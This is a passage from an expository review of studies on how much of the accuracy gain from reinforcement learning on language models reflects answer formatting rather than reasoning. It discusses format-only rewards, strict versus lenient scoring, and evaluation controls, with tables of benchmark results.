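Another way to measure the role of format is to train a model with a reward that doesn't depend on correctness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this while studying why reinforcement learning on a single algebra problem had raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on MATH500 from 36.0% to 72.8%. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so format was an obvious possible explanation for the gain.

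They trained another copy on the same problem but gave a reward of 1 whenever the grading program could find an answer, right or wrong. This copy reached 65.4% and achieved 80% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 17.6% before training, 29.2% with the format-only reward and 35.0% with the correctness reward, so the format-only reward produced 67% of the gain. Training on 1,209 problems instead of one gave similar results with both rewards.

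Unlike in Lyu's study, the base model had not been giving correct answers outside the box. Wang and colleagues asked another language model whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere. It found one in 35.8% of the base model's responses, almost the same as the 36.0% that the ordinary grader had marked correct. For the trained model near the end of the run, the two figures were 74.6% and 74.0%. Putting these numbers into Lyu's formula gives a format share of −2%.

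The format-only reward must therefore have changed more than the position of the answer. About 40% of the base model's responses to MATH500 ended in repetition, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may have kept the model from reaching a final answer. A model can earn the format reward only if it finishes, and a model that finishes more often gets more answers right. The resulting improvement counts as a format effect in their experiment but as a real gain under Lyu's formula.

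Lyu's pilot study had a similar result. With a different prompt, the format share for one Qwen pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86% and 88% under the main prompts. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. When the models did give a readable answer, they were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model giving readable answers more often.

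### Gains that continue after the format settles

If training only taught format, accuracy should stop rising once the model uses the format reliably. In the one-problem experiment, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 60% to 97% in the first 60 steps, while accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, the share with a boxed answer fell slightly, but accuracy rose to 74.0%. This later gain of 21 problems out of 500 is modest but hard to attribute to boxing.

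The choice of training problem also mattered. In the original problem, the model must find a wind speed by setting up an equation and then taking a cube root. Training on the cube root alone gave an average of 30.0% over the six benchmarks, hardly more than training with a format-only reward.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same order of events in a small Qwen model. They measured strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer inside the trained answer tags, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the tags. Brief training raised the share of responses with tags from 9.2% to 53.3% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less.

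The researchers produced almost the same effect without training the base model. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity that reinforcement learning had strengthened, mostly related to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and other formatting, and added these patterns to the base model as it generated text. Its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%. When they continued training for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so by then hardly any correct answers failed strict grading because of their tags.

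Chang and colleagues compared strict and lenient scoring across several models and prompts. Their strict extractor takes the first number after hash signs, and the lenient one falls back on the last number in the response. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | Prompt | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
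| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reworded | 54.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | With one example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Default | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Default | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Default | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |

For the smallest Qwen model, changing the prompt cut the strict gain from 64 points to 17 or 20, but the lenient gain stayed at about 4. These are mathematics problems, on which Lyu found almost no format gain with extractors that look for boxed answers. The base models in Lyu's study already boxed their mathematics answers, but several of these models often failed to use hash signs. The size of a format gain therefore depends on whether the base model already uses the answer format the extractor requires, not just on the subject of the test. In three settings, Chang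 and colleagues also had people judge what each response's final answer was, and the strict gains were again larger than the gains in correct answers.

A method can also beat a format-only reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for confidence, meaning concentrating probability on few tokens, without using the correct answers. Across six models and five benchmarks, this reward raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 for a format-only reward. The confidence reward did better in 25 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs and was less than a point behind in each of the other five. Its largest lead was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with the confidence reward.

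That test has only 30 problems. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The results show that confidence training did more than fix the answer format on those questions, but they are weaker evidence that it improved reasoning on new ones.

### Controls that separate format from ability

No single control covers every way in which format can affect a score.

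| Control | What it isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score the stored responses of both models again with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer | Correct answers that the first extractor missed | Gains from finishing responses more often |
| Report how often each model gives a readable answer, and its accuracy when it does | The effect of answering at all | Differences in which questions each model answers |
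| Train another copy with a format-only reward | What a correctness reward adds beyond a readable answer | Unread answers, if the extractor stays the same |
| Show the base model a solved example in the prompt | Gains that need no training | Reasoning that the example itself prompts |
| Ask for a format that training did not reward | Damage to instruction following | Changes in mathematical ability |

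Wang and colleagues also put their training problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which raised its MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on that problem raised accuracy to 79.2%. Prompting with four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation code gave only 59.2%, so comparing training with that weaker prompt would have made its benefit look much larger.

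Rescoring is the easiest control because it needs no new training or responses. It works only if the second extractor isn't biased toward either model, so Lyu required it to find answers in at least half of each model's responses and at rates within 20 percentage points of each other. People or language models can then read a sample of the responses in which it found no answer. On multiple-choice tests, a grader can also avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. The default version of MMLU in one widely used evaluation program does this, but it doesn't let the model reason in writing before it answers.
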